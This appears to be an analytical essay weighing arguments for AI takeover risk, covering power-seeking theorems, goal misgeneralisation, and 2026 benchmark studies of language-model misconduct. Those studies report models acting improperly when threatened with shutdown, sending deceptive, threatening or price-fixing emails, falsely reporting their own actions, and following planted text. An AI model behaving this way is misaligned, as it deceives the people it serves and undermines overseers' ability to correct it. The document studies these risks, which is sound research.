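The argument for catastrophe needs the last claim, but most defences support only the first. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Likewise, an AI system might find power useful and still not want to take it from everyone else.

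Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would seek power. Their theorems mostly build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple version, a system can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, staying on is best 75% of the time. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examined such results, and Thorstad's 2026 paper concludes that they don't establish the strongest claim either. The example above illustrates why, since staying on is very different from taking over the world.

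Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may be of limited use for predicting behaviour, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that advanced systems would resist shutdown to a catastrophic degree.

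Thorstad also doubts that training will produce goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly. Thorstad put this idea to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. The model's answer is good evidence against the old story in which an AI takes a simple instruction literally because it doesn't understand what people care about.

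A system's rejection of the tumour plan is much weaker evidence against Ngo and colleagues' argument. They expect capable systems to understand what people want, but point out that a system's goals come from training, which favours whatever earns high rewards. A system with good goals would reject the plan, but so would a system with bad goals that knew which answer people wanted, so the test can't show which kind of goals a system has.

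Thorstad's standard may also be stricter than Carlsmith's argument requires. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but Carlsmith needs only some of the systems in use to do so. If thousands of organisations run their own systems, a small minority could cause serious damage. Carlsmith would still have to show that the rest of the world, including the well-behaved AI systems, couldn't stop them.

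In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith pointed out that the classic arguments also assume AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. A system in that position has little to lose by trying. If a takeover would be difficult and the system would lose a lot by failing, it has to weigh the risks, and its behavior is much harder to predict.

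These objections barely affect Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which doesn't involve systems that seek power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario and Kasirzadeh's on other grounds, saying that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress may be hard to sustain in a declining society, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and a great deal of investment. A serious economic or political breakdown could therefore halt the progress that caused it. This problem is greater for Kasirzadeh, whose scenario ends in collapse, than for Kulveit and colleagues, who think the economy might appear to thrive while people lose influence over it.

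### Can people correct the problem in time?

If people reliably noticed and corrected dangerous trends, all four arguments would fail together. There are some reasons to hope they would. Drug companies compete fiercely and gain a lot by being first, but Carlsmith notes that they haven't abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market pressure. Grace and Young mention that people have so far avoided being overpowered by companies, even though companies are more capable than any individual. Carlsmith also expects some serious but limited failures before any catastrophe, which would give people a chance to react. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

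Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. Carlsmith uses it as an example of a danger that persists because the people who cause it suffer only part of the harm, and he is pessimistic about international cooperation on AI for similar reasons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that problems with AI would become harder to correct as they grew, because people would be trying to correct them through governments and markets that already depended on people less.

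Threats may not work either. Countries often restrain one another by threatening retaliation, but deterrence requires the two sides to have roughly comparable power, as the replies to critics of *AI Survival Stories* point out. People could probably deter an AI system slightly more capable than themselves, but perhaps not a vastly more capable one. So the two premises that all the arguments share are not independent. The further AI surpasses people, the less likely it is that people could correct a serious mistake.

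## Does agreement among experiments and forecasts strengthen the case for AI risk?

An experiment can produce evidence for or against AI risk, whereas a list of arguments for AI risk includes only the arguments in favor. Researchers have proved theorems about power-seeking, trained small agents to see what goals they learn, and tested commercial large language models. If the results agree, they might support two premises of the arguments for loss of control: that training gives some systems bad goals, and that such systems seek power.

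### Is there a model hierarchy for AI?

The simplest level is mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent's power as its average ability to achieve many different goals. Suppose each outcome is worth a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can pick the better of two gets 2/3, and one that can pick the best of three gets 3/4.

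For most goals, staying on is better than shutting down when it leaves more outcomes to choose from. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown with that of another outcome produces a goal that makes staying on the best choice. Goals that favour shutting down therefore can't outnumber goals that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove results of this kind for many environments. In the video game Pac-Man, only one final state remains once a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of assigning rewards, even ones unrelated to the game's score.

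The proofs assume an agent that always makes the best possible choice, in a world with a finite number of states that it can observe completely. Trained systems rarely choose that well. "Most" also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, whereas developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power in this sense takes power away from others.

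The next level consists of small agents that researchers train themselves. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but usually ran past the coin to the end. In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, which left it unclear whether colour or shape mattered. They then made the agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

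Other researchers have repeated the CoinRun result. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The problem is also easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last fifth of the level.

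But these fixes were easy because the researchers already knew which two goals the training had failed to separate. The agents also have no information about people, and running to the right gives them no power over anyone.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 35 simulated workplace scenarios for *AM-Bench* and ran each one 25 times on ten large language models from five companies. While doing routine office tasks, the model comes across a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or restrict its access to data, and an opportunity to do something improper that might help it. Zhang and colleagues took the threats from the theory of instrumental convergence. They then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows how often the models misbehaved, with the average for all ten in the last column.

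| Scenario contains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and opportunity | 62.1% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 24% |
| Opportunity only | 34.5% | 18.1% | 0.4% | 17% |
| Threat only | 34.9% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Neither | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The benchmark doesn't test the later steps of the argument for AI risk. Breaking a rule in a simulated office doesn't show that a model could gain lasting power or that it has goals beyond its task. Another language model scored the responses. Its scores agreed fairly well with a human expert's on a sample of 105 responses, though it sometimes misclassified neutral phrases as malicious.

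### Has anyone traced one mechanism through the levels?

Climate scientists can trace the same mechanism, carbon dioxide's absorption of heat, from a calculation on paper to a GCM. None of these AI studies traces a single mechanism in this way. The theorems concern what an ideal planner would do with a given goal, the CoinRun experiments concern which goal an agent learns, and the workplace scenarios concern what a model does under pressure. Each tests a different step in the argument, so a success in one isn't a second test of another.

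The key-collecting agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an example comes closest to connecting experiment and theory. Langosco and colleagues rewarded it only for opening chests, but it learned to pursue keys for their own sake. It collected more keys than it could use, which an ideal planner with the goal of opening chests would not do. This looked like the resource gathering that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but it came from a different mechanism from the one in the theorems.

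Removing the threat from a workplace scenario works like the mechanism-denial experiments in climate science. Doing so lowered the average rate of misconduct from 24% to 17%, and the rate rose slightly for two of the smaller models. If the models misbehaved only to protect their ability to pursue goals, the rate should have fallen to almost nothing. A threat makes misconduct more likely in most of the models, but much of it occurs without one.

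Language models learn from human writing, so they may misbehave under threat because people do, even if they have no aim of staying in operation. Zhang and colleagues borrowed their framework from criminology, where pressure, opportunity and self-justification explain why people commit fraud. Imitation and self-preservation both predict more misconduct under threat, so the benchmark can't distinguish between them.

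Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of its responses, but only 30% of all its responses included written reasoning that showed it had noticed the threat and the opportunity, recognised that taking the opportunity would be wrong, and justified its choice. It therefore misbehaved without complete reasoning of this kind in at least 24.6% of its responses. This is only weak evidence against deliberate planning, because written reasoning may leave out much of what led to an action.

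### Similar misconduct in models from several companies

Two other studies from 2026 used very different set-ups. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined simulations in which language models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The models were told to make a profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. The researchers classified 2,583 emails that the models sent one another and found that 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices, with false claims the most common. Such emails appeared in all 20 simulations, which involved 13 models in total.

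In the simulation, receiving a misaligned email multiplied the odds of a misaligned reply by 1.65, which would raise a 12.6% chance to about 19%. Running low on stock had a similar effect. A model's business performance did not predict how often it misbehaved.

In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models ordinary requests in a simulated company, such as replying to a customer or checking a support ticket. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. The rate was between 22% and 24% for the four best models and 55% for the worst. Every model made false claims about its actions or the company's records at least once and was misled at least once by text the researchers had planted.

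Many of these violations don't require a bad goal. In one task, 16 of the 19 models relied on planted chat messages saying that someone had reopened a closed support ticket, rather than on the official record. This happened in 47 of 57 runs and shows poor judgement about whom to trust. Telling a customer that a record was updated when the system had refused the change is more worrying, but even this could be carelessness. A low violation rate doesn't mean that a model is useful either, since one of the four best models completed only 30 of its 123 runs correctly.

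The studies agree that today's models sometimes act improperly without being asked to, whichever company made them. They differ on how often this happens, much as climate models can agree on the direction of a change but not its size. They also measure different things. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an important exception. Its rate of 0.2% in the workplace scenarios shows that a capable model can almost entirely avoid this kind of misconduct, at least in those tests.

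### When the models are the thing studied

Shared ancestry makes agreement among climate models weaker evidence because scientists use the models to learn about the Earth. In these experiments, researchers are studying the language models themselves. If a vet finds the same heart defect in 13 breeds of dog, the breeds' common ancestry doesn't make the finding less true. That ancestry may explain the defect, and it gives the vet a reason to expect the defect in a fourteenth breed, but much less reason to expect it in cats.

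Similar misconduct in models from several companies is good evidence about other models built by similar methods. But the case for AI risk concerns future systems that may be far more capable, and agreement among today's models can't show whether companies will build those systems in much the same way. The experiments are more relevant if they do, but if companies change their methods, we may learn little more about future systems from thirteen related models than from one.

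Language models that researchers use to measure results may also share errors. Li and colleagues used one model to classify the emails, then repeated the whole process with judges from two other model families. The rate and mix of misconduct stayed much the same. This agreement is less reassuring if different models often make the same mistakes.

### How much do language models' errors overlap?

Large language models' errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

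When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority sometimes outvoted a correct answer.

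Language models seem to all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number of cases.

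Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied models as judges. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The formula for the effective number of climate models then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. If the same correlation applied to the three judges in the vending-machine study, they would provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent judges. The correlation may not apply, since classifying an email is a different task.

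Choosing judges from different companies doesn't help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two judges both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two judges each wrongly accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues tested simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Pairing classifiers from different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared mistakes rose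 slightly.

Judges can also make the same mistake because they use the same definition. In Rovai (2026), *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, two programs counted objects in satellite catalogues by different methods and agreed on all seven totals. Three totals were wrong, and both programs had used the same mistaken definitions. Rovai then asked language models to write independent checks of one of these totals, and 72 of 75 repeated the error. AI judges that apply the same definition of misconduct could similarly agree on a rate that is much too high or too low.

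The studies of misconduct have some protection against this. Sadon and colleagues used ordinary code to flag possible violations and had a person read every flagged run, so errors common to language models can't explain their 40%. Li and colleagues used a language model to pick out factual claims but checked those claims against the simulation's records with code, so the finding that models make false claims doesn't rest only on other models' outputs.

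### Sixteen models that wrote nearly the same thing

Some tasks have no single right answer, so researchers can't compare errors. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much the answers differed. They had 16 models from ten families write assessments of 15 invented psychotherapy cases, 30 times each. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the texts in pairs. A similarity of 1 means two texts match, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

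The Vendi Score turns a table of these similarities into an effective number of different texts:

V = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The p's are the table's eigenvalues divided by the number of texts. The eigenvalues show how the variety is spread out, and one large eigenvalue means the texts are mostly alike. For two texts with similarity s, the p's are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated texts score 2, two identical texts score 1, and two texts with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2.

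The 16 models scored 1.69 on average. Sixteen texts from one model scored 1.43, so using sixteen different models added only about a quarter of a text. (The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the instructions varied more between the single model's texts.)

This result doesn't mean that 16 studies of misconduct provide less evidence than two would. All the texts described the same case in the same format, so some similarity was inevitable. The score also measures variety, not error, so similar assessments might all be good. It was no higher for cases that a therapist had written to allow several interpretations, so it may miss the differences that matter most to a clinician.

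### Evidence that the problem is manageable

Newer versions misbehaved less often in the workplace scenarios. The rate fell from 12.5% for GPT-5.4 to 4.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is evidence against the premise that people will fail to correct the problem in time, since companies appear to be correcting it already.

It would be weak evidence if the companies had only taught their models to pass such tests. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic examined this possibility in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. Training on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the model's own misconduct in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite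 different from acting. Training on documents that explained how the model should behave and why also helped. Some alignment training therefore carries over to new situations, which, according to the argument from bad goals, will be hard to achieve. The experiments don't show that it would carry over to a system much more capable than its trainers.

In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

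The two organisations agree that the risk is low today, but why it is low matters more for judging future risk. Carlsmith and the optimists would both expect systems of limited ability to pose little risk of catastrophe, so a low risk today hardly favours either side, and this reason for low risk disappears as the systems improve. If the risk were low because alignment training demonstrably worked, that would be evidence against the case for AI risk.

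### Forecasts as an ensemble

Surveys collect the opinions of whoever agrees to answer, so they are ensembles of opportunity too. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest, with 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was higher, about 16%, because a minority gave very high answers.

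The wording of the question made a large difference. A separate group answered a narrower question, about extinction or loss of power caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was higher, at 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, so at least part of the difference comes from how people respond to the wording. Both medians therefore reflect the wording as well as the experts' views.

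Forecasters with a good record on other subjects were less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their forecasts barely moved closer together.

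These people had read many of the same arguments and seen the same public results, so thousands of answers may contain only a few independent judgements. If the respondents' errors had an average correlation of 0.3, all 2,778 answers would be about as informative as three independent ones. The tournament groups shared information and still didn't converge, which shows that sharing information doesn't force people to agree. It also means that at least one group was badly wrong about the probability or was using the evidence badly.

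The forecasters have so far erred in the same direction, underestimating the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The researchers in the large surveys have also had to move their dates earlier. In 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047.

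These mistakes support the premise that AI will become very capable, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people will keep control of it. The tournament's organisers checked its short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that people worried about extinction had been about as accurate as people who weren't, so that record gives no basis for choosing between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.
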